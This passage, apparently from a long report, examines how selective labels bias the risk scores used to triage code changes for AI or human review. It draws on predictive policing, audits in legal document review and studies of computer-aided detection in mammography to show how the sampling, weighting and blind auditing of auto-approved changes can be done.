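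The other distortion comes from repairs. When a reviewer spots a dangerous fault and the author fixes it, the change lands without causing an incident, so the records show a safe change. But triage depends on what the change would have done if nobody had read it. Pretrial data would have the same problem if a court sent a car to fetch an unreliable defendant and then recorded that he came on his own.

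| Where the label comes from | Changes that people read | Changes that nobody read | Effect on a retrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found in review | Recorded if the reviewer notices | Never recorded | Heavily reviewed code looks too risky |
| Production incidents | Only from faults the reviewer missed | From any fault | Heavily reviewed code looks too safe |

Meta's Diff Risk Score is trained on incidents, so the main threat to its accuracy is flaws that get fixed before they cause one. Meta also uses the score to assign extra reviewers to its riskiest diffs. If those reviewers prevent incidents, the next version of the score will underestimate the risk of such diffs.

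Both distortions can affect RADAR's test of its bot runbooks, because the test counts past incidents, reverts and human rejections. Once a runbook qualifies, RADAR lands many of its diffs unread, and people can reject only the diffs they look at. If Meta divides rejections by all the runbook's diffs, the rate falls because people review fewer of them. If it divides by only the diffs that people reviewed, the rate may rise, because those are now the riskier ones. Either way, Meta can't directly compare a runbook's rejection rate before and after it qualified.

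### Equal risk, unequal records

Suppose the online shop makes 1,000 changes a month to its checkout and 1,000 to its sales reports, and 20 changes in each group contain a defect. Engineers read all the checkout changes and none of the report changes. They notice and record 10 of the 20 checkout defects. Of the 20 report defects, 2 show up in production by the end of the month.

The team combines these records and retrains its model, which sees 10 defects per 1,000 checkout changes and 2 per 1,000 report changes. It rates checkout changes five times as risky, although the two groups are equally likely to be faulty. (One of the 10 defects that the reviewers missed would probably reach production too, which would make the ratio slightly worse.)

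If the team had counted only production defects, it would have seen about 1 from the checkout changes and 2 from the report changes. The model would then have rated the report changes twice as risky as the checkout changes.

A team could reach the five-to-one ratio from a nearly even start. Suppose it can read 1,000 changes a month and initially picks 600 checkout changes and 400 report changes at random. Reviewers record 6 defects in the checkout and 4 in the reports. A model trained on those totals ranks the checkout higher, so the next month the team reads 1,000 checkout changes and no report changes. The records now show 10 checkout defects and 2 report defects, which seems to confirm the ranking. But the defect rates in the first month were the same, 6 in 600 and 4 in 400, and the model was trained on totals that ignored how many changes people had read.

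Production labels create a different feedback loop. When people read the checkout changes, they catch defects before release, so the changes look safe and the retrained model moves the reviewers to changes in the reports code. Checkout defects then reach customers, incidents rise, and the next version of the model moves the reviewers back. The loop corrects itself, but each correction comes only after more incidents.

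### Police patrols that confirm their own predictions

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a feedback loop in software that tells police where to patrol. It models a city with one officer and two areas as an urn, with red balls for crimes recorded in one area and black balls for crimes recorded in the other. Each day the officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour.

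When both areas have the same crime rate, the mix of balls settles at a random proportion that depends on the starting mix, so the system never learns that the areas are alike. When the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the system ends up sending the officer to the higher-crime area every day. Ensign and colleagues prove both results. They also simulated the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, one area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model converged on sending it 100%.

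Including crimes that residents report, which come in wherever the police are, reduced the error but didn't remove it. Production incidents play a similar role in code, but review reduces the number of incidents, whereas Ensign and colleagues assume patrols don't affect how many crimes residents report. Triage by threshold can also produce runaway feedback faster than the urn, because it doesn't select at random. In the shop's case, one month of slightly uneven records sent every reviewer to the checkout code.

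This evidence consists of a proof and simulations rather than observations of a police force. It assumes that officers find crimes at the true rate in each area, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their repair might fail otherwise. Later research has concentrated on correcting the data. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used the near-random assignment of New York bail judges to correct for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. Their algorithms eliminated the measured discrimination and predicted misconduct more accurately. The method required no experimental releases, but it depends on many judges who differ in leniency and see similar cases.

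### Defects that surface months later

Labels for unread changes also arrive slowly, a delay that software researchers call verification latency. *IRJIT* (2022) describes the usual practice of waiting a fixed time, then labeling a change clean if nobody has traced a defect to it. Evaluations that ignore the delay train models on labels that would not have been available at the time, and can give false estimates of performance. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes a study by Cabral, Minku and colleagues in which developers took between one day and more than 11 years to discover defects. The median delays were typically close to 90 days or lower, and the study recommends a 90-day wait as a compromise.

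Reviewers record a defect within days of the change, but users may take months to find one, so a model trained on recent changes is the most biased. Suppose the shop's users eventually run into every defect that review misses, half of them within 90 days. A team that waited 90 days before labelling would count 10 defects in the report changes and 15 in the checkout changes (10 from review and 5 from production). The model would then rate checkout changes 1.5 times as risky as report changes, instead of five times. However, it would have no data from the most recent three months, which is a serious drawback when AI tools are changing how people write code.

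RADAR evaluates a runbook on its last 60 days. Incidents probably surface faster than ordinary defects, but a fault in a monthly billing job would have only one or two chances to appear in that time.

In *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) measured how often defective code is labelled clean because its defects haven't been found yet. They studied 19 open-source Apache projects with more than 4,000 defects and labelled each class (a unit of Java code) twice, first using only the defects known when a team would have trained its model, then with years of hindsight. In the median project, the early labels were wrong for 46% of the defective classes. In Tajo, the worst case, they were wrong for 1,034 of 1,261.

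Models trained on the early labels had a median recall about 90% lower than the same models trained with hindsight, while precision hardly changed. Their flags were about as reliable as before, but they flagged far too little. This is dangerous for triage because changes with missed faults are wrongly passed. Test data with early labels also misses faults, and *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020) concludes that tests using such data probably can't identify the best model.

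To fix this, Falessi and colleagues dropped recent "clean" labels from the training data but kept the "defective" ones, because a defect that has been found remains known. Dropping the clean labels from the latest release raised recall by 41% and precision by 17% on average. Dropping them from the last two releases raised recall by 67% and left precision almost unchanged. Dropping them from the last three cut precision by 27%, because the models then had too little data, and what remained was old.

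Some vulnerabilities go unlabelled unless someone looks for them. For *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022), two experienced researchers spent more than 100 hours verifying known and previously undiscovered vulnerabilities in Firefox. Automatic labelling takes less effort, but the methods disagree. In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), Tran, Nguyen and colleagues built 28 datasets from about 140,000 commits to OpenSSL and the Linux kernel, using different ways of finding which commits had introduced a vulnerability. The usual first step is to identify the commits that fixed one. Two automatic methods for doing this in OpenSSL agreed on only 16 commits, and each found more than 100 that the other missed. Methods can also disagree when tracing a fix back to the original mistake. For one OpenSSL vulnerability, two standard algorithms identified different commits.

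The most reliable way to rank commits by risk combined manually identified fixes with a tracing algorithm designed for vulnerabilities. An automatic method that kept only fixes identified with fairly high confidence did about as well as manual identification, so a team could probably skip much of the manual work.

Kapel and colleagues, in their work on ING's model, suggest refining it by having experts label each change it flags "useful" or "not useful". This would take little effort and help to remove false alarms. But the experts would label only flagged changes, so the model would never learn from them about a dangerous change that it had passed.

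### Letting chance decide a few routes

The most direct fix is to have people read a small random sample of the changes that the score would let through unread. Reading 50 of the shop's 1,000 report changes each month, at $50 per review, would cost $2,500. Those 50 contain one defect on average, and reviewers catch a defect half the time. The team would find nothing in about 60% of months and would need more than a year to get a usable estimate. Lawyers who check what their document-sorting software discards have worked out in more detail how large these samples must be.

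Randomly skipping review for changes that would normally get it is harder to accept. Letting 50 checkout changes a month through unread would show what happens without review, which is what a triage model should predict. It would also let through, on average, half a defect a month that a reviewer would have caught. That would cost $10,000 a month if a checkout defect costs $20,000, but $500,000 a month if a defect costs $1 million, and no sensible company would run the experiment at that price. Teams could restrict it to changes just above the threshold and release them in stages, so that a fault reaches few customers.

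A program has to make the random choice and engineers have to follow it. If they can decline to read a boring change, or ask for a reader when they feel uneasy, the sample again depends on their judgment.

### Weighting records by the chance of review

Random routing also makes it possible to repair the rest of the records. Let π be the chance that a change had of going to a reader. The team counts each defect found in review not once but

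1/π

times. In the month when the shop read 600 checkout changes and 400 report changes, the 6 checkout defects become 6/0.6 = 10, and the 4 report defects become 4/0.4 = 10. The two groups come out equal, as they should. Survey statisticians have used this correction, known as inverse-probability weighting, since Horvitz and Thompson described it in 1952.

Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records. If police go to an area 90% of the time, their filter drops 90% of the crimes that police discover there. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the filtered version fluctuated around the correct split between areas, while the unfiltered version swung widely and didn't settle on it. The filter changes only the program's input, so a team that buys its risk score from a vendor could use the filter too, provided the vendor retrains on the team's data. But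 discarding records is wasteful when harmful changes are as rare as they are in code.

Weighting also makes the estimates noisy. If the team reads only 5% of report changes, each defect it finds counts as 20. The estimate for the reports would be zero in about 60% of months and at least 20 in the rest. The long-run average is 10, which is correct, but if the team retrained every month, the estimated risk of report changes would jump up and down even when the actual risk stayed the same.

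Weighting also fails if some changes had no chance of being read, because their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is common, since human deciders always make the same choice on some cases. Threshold triage sends every change above the line to a reader and none below it, so weighting can't help a company that doesn't also route some changes at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) summarises one way round this, which is to assume that a case would have turned out badly if several deciders consistently reject it. This is reasonable when experts reject a lot, but code reviewers approve nearly everything, so their agreement is little evidence of how a change would turn out.

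The team also has to know π, which it does when a program selects changes for review at random, but not when engineers request reviews for reasons that nobody records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in comparable cases the data may support only a range of possible answers. A single estimate requires that the recorded facts account for which cases were selected and that similar cases could have gone either way.

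Weighting also can't correct for reviewers who spot some kinds of defect better than others. If checkout code and report code each contain 20 defects, and reviewers catch half of those in checkout code but only a tenth of those in report code, even perfectly weighted records would show 10 defects in checkout code and 2 in report code. The model would again rate checkout code five times as risky. To predict production incidents, the team instead trains only on unread changes and weights each by the inverse of its chance of going unread, so the training data doesn't depend on which defects reviewers can spot.

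### Comparing teams with different thresholds

Companies could also copy the comparison of judges. At Meta, each organisation sets its own RADAR thresholds, so some leave more changes unread than others. Suppose one team leaves 80% of its changes unread and another leaves 60%. To test a new risk score, the company takes the first team's unread changes, removes the quarter that the new score rates riskiest, and compares the number of incidents caused by the rest with the number caused by the second team's unread changes. If the first number is lower, the new score is better than the second team's triage for selecting which changes to leave unread.

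This requires no extra reviews and causes no extra incidents, but the comparison is weaker than in court. Judges receive defendants almost at random, while teams work on their own code. A team may have chosen a loose threshold because its changes are safer, and the comparison would then attribute that difference to the new score. Unlike jailed defendants, reviewed changes can also still cause incidents, so counting only the unread ones leaves out part of the harm. A company could address the differences between teams by randomly assigning thresholds to similar teams. If teams refuse, it could randomize individual changes near the threshold, but that is random routing again, with the drawbacks described above.

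When a tool assigns reviewers in rotation, chance determines whether a change goes to a careful or a hasty reviewer, much as it determines whether a defendant goes to a strict or a lenient judge. If the changes that went to careful reviewers later cause fewer incidents, the difference estimates how many incidents careful reading prevents. The company can use that estimate to correct the "safe" labels of changes that reviewers repaired. The estimate covers only changes that still go to people, so it applies to fewer changes as automatic approval expands.

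## Legal document review and code audits: random checks of what the machine passed over

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, which may be a few thousand emails among millions. One reviewer reading 300 documents a day would need nine years to read a million, according to *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024). Lawyers therefore use software that learns from their decisions about which documents are relevant and ranks the rest by likely relevance. They read from the top until relevant documents become scarce and leave the others unread.

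Lawyers check the documents they have set aside by reading a random sample of them. They need a check like this because searchers are poor judges of their own success. In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, described by O'Halloran and colleagues, experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20%. A software team can sample its auto-approved changes in the same way, but a fault in code is harder to recognise than a relevant email.

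### What the elusion rate leaves out

The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Suppose lawyers discard 900,000 of a million documents, read 1,500 of those at random, and find 6 relevant ones. The elusion rate in the sample is 0.4%, so the discarded documents probably include about 3,600 relevant ones.

Whether that is a good result depends on how many relevant documents the lawyers had already found. If they had found 60,000, they missed 3,600 of 63,600, and their recall is 94%. If they had found 2,400, they missed 3,600 of 6,000, and their recall is 40%. The elusion rate is the same in both cases. Relativity, which makes widely used review software, advises customers in *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* to estimate recall as well as elusion, and to consider how common relevant documents are when interpreting the elusion rate.

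This matters even more for code because harmful changes are usually rarer than relevant documents. In the earlier example of a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the harmful ones, 8 harmful changes remain among 9,000 unread changes. The elusion rate is only 0.09%, even though the model missed 40% of the harmful changes. A model that flagged changes at random would have an elusion rate of 0.2%. An audit of 300 unread changes would find no harmful changes 77% of the time with the useful model and 55% of the time with the random one, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them.

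### A patent case with two relevant documents in 2,397

*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent dispute in Illinois, shows that a low elusion rate may not settle much. Deal Genius had used keyword searches, not machine learning, to find the emails O2COOL wanted. It produced 54 documents, then sampled 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 that its searches had not returned. Two were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

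Philip Favro, the special master whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, calculated in July 2023 that about 530 relevant documents remained in the pile, which had grown to 662,502. Because the random sample had turned up only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. Missing 530 would be a terrible result compared with the 54 documents, but a fair one compared with the more than 2,000 others that Deal Genius had produced late in the case.

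By the time Favro made that estimate, an extra search proposed by O2COOL had already turned up 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. Favro therefore doubted the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search. The order was sensible because that search had found only 18 new documents to read. But the sample covered 0.4% of the pile, so it would have missed all 28 about nine times out of ten even if Deal Genius had done everything right.

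Favro also noted that the pile contained perhaps hundreds of thousands of emails from outside the relevant period, because Deal Genius had collected two people's entire mailboxes. Adding irrelevant documents to a pile lowers its elusion rate, even though the number of missed documents stays the same. Likewise, if a company starts auto-approving thousands of routine version updates, the share of faulty changes among its automatic approvals falls, even if the number of faulty ones doesn't change.

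The sample size in this case follows a convention. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces the profession's "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents to a calculation that a sample of this size estimates elusion to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Two percentage points of Deal Genius's pile is about 13,000 documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that describing a sample by its margin of error wrongly suggests that lawyers know their recall just as precisely.

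### Mistakes outside the discard pile

A second criticism concerns relevant documents that a person read and wrongly rejected. These never reach the pile that the lawyers sample.

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a study of about 45,000 documents from an opioid case. A team of 24 people, working with ranking software, sampled the documents the software had discarded in the standard way, found nothing relevant, and so estimated the team's recall at 100%. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 from the full set without knowing how anyone had classified them. Based on that sample, the team's recall was 64%. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant, and the software had then learned from those wrong labels.

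The expert judged 73 of his 1,000 documents relevant. The team's recall was 64%, so about 26 relevant documents were among the roughly 880 it had rejected or left unread, an elusion rate of 3%. *Results Are In*, by Robert Keeling, one of the study's authors, gives the same rate. An AI review tool had 88% recall and 1% elusion on the same documents, though Keeling's article appears on the website of Relativity, which makes the tool.

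O'Halloran and colleagues had found similar gaps in an Irish lawsuit, where barristers searched 169,000 documents. The table shows the recall each method gave for the same commercial software on the six topics for which the team could compare methods.

| Topic | Discard pile, read by the original reviewer | Same sample, read by an independent reviewer | Blind sample of all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
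| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The team wants lawyers to abandon the elusion test, arguing in part that reviewers are lenient with a pile they know is "supposed to be" irrelevant, especially when finding something would prolong the job. That is plausible, but the table gives it little support. If the original reviewers had been lenient, an independent reader should have found more missed documents and the recall estimate should have dropped, but it dropped for only two of the six topics. Most of the gap probably comes from errors in the documents reviewers had already read. The swing from 91% to 40% on topic 9 also shows how far a few disputed documents can move the estimate when relevant ones are rare.

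Two members of the team, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, created the rival software that the study found superior. For an antitrust case about chicken prices, Grossman also wrote the validation method that courts now tend to prefer. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken* describes how an expert reads a mix of 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody read, without knowing which are which.

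Because the method samples the three groups at different rates, the lawyers must scale up each result. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example in which reviewers kept 250,000 documents, rejected 750,000 and left 4 million unread in the discard pile. Checking only the discard pile gives an estimated recall of 76%. But the expert finds that 200 of the 500 rejected documents sampled were relevant, which scales up to 300,000, and that 50 of the 500 kept documents sampled were not. Counting these errors lowers the estimate to 37%. The example is extreme, since its reviewers rejected more than half of the relevant documents they read. Its author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who gain from stricter checks. Still, judges in two large cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices, have refused to let a defendant rely on a check of the discard pile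 alone.

An audit of auto-approved code changes measures only the faults that triage let through unread. To learn how safe its whole process is, a team also needs to audit changes that people read and approved. It can then compare the fault rates of the two kinds if it audits them together.

### Auditing 10,000 changes with a sample of 300

Suppose a company auto-approves 10,000 changes a month, and engineers audit 300 of them at random and find no faults. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the changes could still be faulty, which is 100 a month. To lower that limit to 0.1%, or 10 changes, the engineers would need about 3,000 clean audits.

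These figures assume that an auditor who reads a faulty change always notices the fault. If auditors catch only a share *a* of faults, a clean audit of *n* changes gives an upper limit of

3 / (*n* × *a*)

With 300 audits and auditors who catch half of all faults, the limit is 2%, or 200 changes. If they catch 30%, the figure used for reviewers in earlier examples, the limit rises to about 330 changes.

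Legal experts make mistakes too, but probably fewer. After the Redgrave expert finished his blind reading, the researchers showed him the AI tool's reasoning on 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the tool had marked relevant. He changed his mind on 10. If those changes were right, he had at first missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron points out that nobody checked whether the tool had corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. The researchers also didn't test whether the tool's reasoning would change his mind about documents he had marked relevant.

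An auditor can usually tell from an email's text whether it is relevant, but the fault in a code change may depend on a file the auditor never opens, as in the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages. For faults like those, *a* may be close to zero, in which case a clean result is almost no evidence that they are absent, however many changes the team audits.

### Planting known faults

A team can estimate *a* by adding, say, 40 faulty changes to the batch that auditors read, without marking them, and counting how many the auditors catch. The planted changes exist only in the review tool and are never merged.

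If the auditors catch 20 of the 40, the best estimate of *a* is 50%, but the true figure could be between about 35% and 65%. The limit on faulty changes after a clean audit of 300 could then be anywhere from 150 to 290 a month. Planting more faults would narrow the range but take more of the auditors' time.

Which faults the team plants matters more than how many. Engineers who invent faults tend to choose ones visible in the edited lines, which makes auditors look better than they are. Old changes that passed review and later broke something are a better source, provided the auditors don't remember them. Auditors who know that faults have been planted will probably also read more carefully than usual. This improves the audit, but the team shouldn't assume that ordinary reviewers catch as much.

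### Hiding the machine's verdict

An auditor who knows that the machine approved a change, and that nothing has gone wrong since, has two reasons to expect it to be fine. The team should hide the approval, the risk score and the AI reviewer's comments from auditors, and mix in changes that the machine sent to people. Hiding this information takes some work, because review tools display it beside every landed change.

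The Redgrave experiment suggests a useful second step. After an auditor records a verdict, the team can show them another AI model's assessment of the change and record any second verdict separately. The first verdict shows what a person finds unaided, and the second may reveal faults they missed. A third reader should settle the cases where the auditor changed their mind, because a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong.

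### Sampling more where it matters

If a team drew 300 changes evenly from the 10,000, it would put most of its effort into documentation and version updates. It can instead sample more heavily from changes that scored just under the threshold, where a wrong verdict is most likely, and from changes to code where a fault would do serious damage. It then scales each group's result up to the size of that group, as the lawyers in the chicken case did.

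| Group | Auto-approved changes | Audited | Found faulty | Estimated faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the threshold | 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 40 |
| Costly if wrong | 500 | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| All others | 8,500 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 5 | 45 |

Without the scaling, the team would estimate 167 faulty changes instead of 45 from the 5 faults found in 300 audits. The team can also use the estimate to decide where to look next. Reading the other 900 changes just under the threshold would cost $45,000 at $50 each and turn up about 36 faults, or $1,250 per fault. That is worth paying if faults there typically cost more than $1,250 to repair after customers find them.

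This design gives weaker evidence about everything else. Finding no faults in 100 audited changes limits the fault rate among "all others" only to 3%, or 255 changes, whereas finding none in 300 audits spread evenly would have limited the number of faulty changes in the whole 10,000 to 100. Concentrating the sample is better for finding faults, while spreading it evenly is better for showing an outside auditor that faults are rare.

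### Deciding beforehand what counts as failure

Lawyers often estimate recall after every batch of documents and stop when the estimate first reaches their target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, prove that this rule is biased. Because estimates vary by chance, the first one to reach the target is likely to be too high, and true recall at that point typically falls short.

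A software team could make the same mistake by loosening its threshold after the first clean audit. Suppose 1% of its unread changes are faulty and its auditors catch every fault in the changes they check. An audit of 300 changes would find no faults only 5% of the time. Over 12 monthly audits, though, the chance of at least one clean result is about 45%, and the team would then let more changes through unread although nothing had improved.

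It is safer to fix the rule before seeing any results. For example, the team could tighten the threshold whenever an audit of 300 changes finds four or more faults. If the true fault rate is 0.5%, this would happen by chance in about 7% of months. If the rate is 2%, it would happen in about 85% of months. The team should also define a fault in advance, because otherwise an engineer who wants to keep the system running can reclassify an awkward finding as a matter of taste.

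### What Mirage, Rewind and Meta check

Three companies described earlier have people look at some AI-approved changes afterwards, but none of them appears to have published what those reviews found.

Mirage's checks are the most thorough. According to its *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, people review every AI-approved change in a weekly session, "covering the full population (not a sample)", and use any gaps they find to improve the tooling. Mirage developed the policy with its outside auditors. Reading everything avoids the uncertainty of sampling, but saves much less labour than skipping review. The main gain is that developers no longer wait for approval. The reviewers also know that an AI approved every change and that most have been running without trouble for days, which are poor conditions for spotting a subtle fault.

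Rewind holds a formal review each quarter. North writes that this involves comparing how often engineers revert AI-approved and human-approved changes, checking for incidents linked to AI approvals, and reading a sample of the bot's comments. Engineers can also rate individual comments, and a manager reviews the ratings each week. These checks are good at finding needless complaints, but when the bot overlooks a fault, there is no comment to sample or rate.

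Rewind's 99% agreement between bot and reviewers comes closer to a real audit, because people also read the changes it covers. For a real audit, Rewind would have to choose those changes at random and hide the bot's verdict from the reviewers.

Meta audits the wrong group of diffs. Deferred review, in which people check a diff after it lands, covers a human-written diff only if it passed RADAR Verification but not RADAR Approval. Adams and colleagues mention no deferred review for bot-written diffs, and each organisation can choose whether to use deferred review. People therefore check the diffs with the weaker clearance and possibly never check the rest. The rest are probably safer on average, but nobody can confirm that without sampling them. Adams and colleagues also report no results from the deferred reviews.

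Meta could audit an adequate sample. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 diffs a day, so 3,000 audits would equal about an eighth of the diffs from one busy day. Auditors who read the code can count faults that haven't yet caused damage, so an audit needs far fewer diffs than a trial that waits for incidents.

### Whether audits undo the savings

Audits add back some of the reading that teams with too few reviewers adopted triage to avoid, but the cost is small for a large company. At $50 a review, auditing 300 of 10,000 changes a month costs $15,000, while reviewing them all would cost $500,000. The sample needn't grow with the number of changes, because 300 audits that find no faults support an upper limit of 1% on the fault rate whether the company auto-approves 10,000 changes or 100,000. But 1% of a larger number is more faulty changes, so a company that expands automatic approval tenfold may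 want a stricter limit and a larger sample.

The objection is stronger for small teams. Rewind handles well over 1,000 pull requests a month and auto-approves about 40% of them, or more than 400. Auditing 300 of those would bring back most of the review work. A small team can instead audit 25 a month and add up the results over a year, but if it switches to a new AI model or rewrites the model's instructions, the results no longer describe a single system and the team has to start counting again.

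Audits also prevent little harm directly. Lawyers can sample the documents they set aside before certifying that their search is complete, and if the sample contains too many relevant ones, they can go back for the rest. Code audits, by contrast, examine changes that have already landed. If engineers read a random 3% of the changes that no one reviewed, they will find at most about 3% of the faults, and some of those will have reached customers. Nearly all of the benefit comes from what the team does next, such as tightening the threshold for skipping human review or searching for similar faults.

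A team can recover some protection by drawing the sample before the changes land. It would pick 3% of the changes that the machine is about to approve and send them, unmarked, to the ordinary review queue, where reviewers could stop any fault they noticed. Only those changes would be delayed. But reviewers in a busy queue often approve without comment, so they would find fewer faults than dedicated auditors. The team could use their results to estimate how much protection it gives up by skipping ordinary review, whereas a careful audit estimates how many faulty changes get through.

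## Breast screening: computer marks and AI triage

An audit of unread changes shows how many faults triage lets through, but not how a machine's output affects the people who read the rest. Breast-screening researchers have measured both. Radiologists have long used software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and more recently AI has also decided how many radiologists read each mammogram. Swedish researchers tested the marks and triage together by randomly assigning more than 100,000 women to that system or to ordinary screening.

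Sensitivity is the share of cancers that radiologists catch, which is the same ratio as recall in code triage. Specificity is the share of healthy women they do not call back for more tests.

### Software that marks suspicious spots

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks images but does not route them, because a radiologist still reads each whole image. It marks patterns typical of cancer, such as masses and clusters of tiny calcium deposits. The marks are meant to stop radiologists from overlooking a spot, and the radiologists judge whether it is dangerous.

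Early systems placed too many marks. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, describe one that marked about 90% of cancers but placed an average of 2.06 marks on each woman's set of four images. If 5 of 1,000 women had cancer, it would place about 2,060 marks and find 4 or 5 of the cancers. Even if it marked each of those cancers twice, once on each image of the breast, more than 99% of its marks would be false.

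### Experiments with unreliable marks

Zheng and colleagues (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, varied the quality of the marks. Seven radiologists each read 120 cases, 85 of them with abnormalities, without marks and with four different sets of marks. In each set, the software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The best marks improved the radiologists' performance, but performance fell as the marks got worse. With poorer marks, the radiologists also missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas.

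Alberdi and colleagues focused on cancers that the software had missed. They gave 20 experienced British film readers 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. For 20 of those cancers, the software had either left the images unmarked or marked only the wrong places. The readers caught 52% of the cancers on average. To check whether the cases were just hard, the team gave them without marks to 19 other readers. These readers caught significantly more, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark.

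The team recruited the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so readers weren't randomly assigned to get the marks. But 12 of the 20 readers with marks were radiologists, compared with only 6 of the 19 without, which, if it mattered, should have helped the group with marks. That group had also used the same software in an earlier trial, where the software missed only about a third of the cancers. The team tried to hide that the software was now missing two-thirds, so readers probably relied on it as much as its earlier performance justified.

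Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 volunteers without medical training as they searched noisy images for a target. Volunteers given simulated CAD, which marked 75% of the targets, found more of the marked targets and fewer of the unmarked ones than volunteers without it. Drew told AuntMinnie that the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out (*CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*). Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern when people searched mammograms for masses. Correct marks reduced misses, while wrong marks increased both misses and false alarms.

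A small average effect can therefore hide large effects in both directions. Alberdi later analysed the earlier British trial, in which 50 readers read 180 cases with and without marks. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the marks made no overall difference, but they improved results for some readers and cases and worsened them for others.

### Why readers miss unmarked cancers

One explanation is that people search less of the image when it has marks, as Drew's volunteers did. His team, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*, suggests that CAD gives people a "sense of certainty", so they stop looking too soon.

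Narrower search can't explain mistakes about spots that a radiologist has already seen. Taplin and colleagues studied radiologists reading 341 mammograms, some from women later diagnosed with cancer. Patient Care Online reports that when the software left a visible abnormality unmarked, radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without the software. They apparently took the missing mark as a sign that the abnormality was harmless. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) replaced the marks with a written message beside the image, and people still relied on it too much, so the marks' tendency to draw the eye is not the only cause.

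The rarity of cancer makes both problems worse. People miss a larger share of targets that seldom appear, as Kunar and colleagues note, and radiologists find cancer in only about 5 of every 1,000 women. Rarity also gives radiologists little practice at catching the software's mistakes. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 25 of them with cancer, and the software marks 90% of those cancers. The radiologist would see only two or three unmarked cancers a year and may never learn about any they miss. When the software marks nothing, it is nearly always right, so trusting it seems sensible.

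Half of Alberdi's cases had cancer, and the software missed most of those cancers, so readers had far more chances to notice its failures than they would at work. They also knew that no patient depended on their answers. These differences from practice could bias the results in either direction, so the laboratory experiments are better evidence that computer marks can cause missed cancers than of how many they cause in clinics.

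### Marks in ordinary clinics

In 2007, Fenton and colleagues studied about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which had started using CAD. After those seven adopted it, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so radiologists called back about 30 more of every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. Cancers found per 1,000 women rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. If that gain was real, it amounts to one more cancer found for every 600 extra false alarms, but it could easily be due to chance.

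Radiologists might have needed time to get used to the marks, and the software improved later. Lehman and colleagues (2015) therefore examined about 626,000 mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, when CAD was common. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without CAD, and false alarms were about equally common. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity when they used it.

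Neither study assigned CAD at random, and clinics that bought it may have differed from those that didn't. But Lehman's comparison of the same radiologists with and without CAD removes differences in skill between readers. Together with the experiments, the two studies are strong evidence that this generation of marks brought clinics little or no benefit.

### Wrong suggestions from newer AI

Modern AI recognises cancer much better than early CAD, so readers have fewer mistakes to catch. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong suggestions affect radiologists. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the radiologists thought came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

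| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that he had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced radiologists, but was surprised that they also affected the most experienced ones. The table compares ratings made after right and wrong suggestions. It doesn't compare reading with AI to reading alone, so it overstates the harm of using AI if the radiologists would have rated some of the mammograms wrongly without it.

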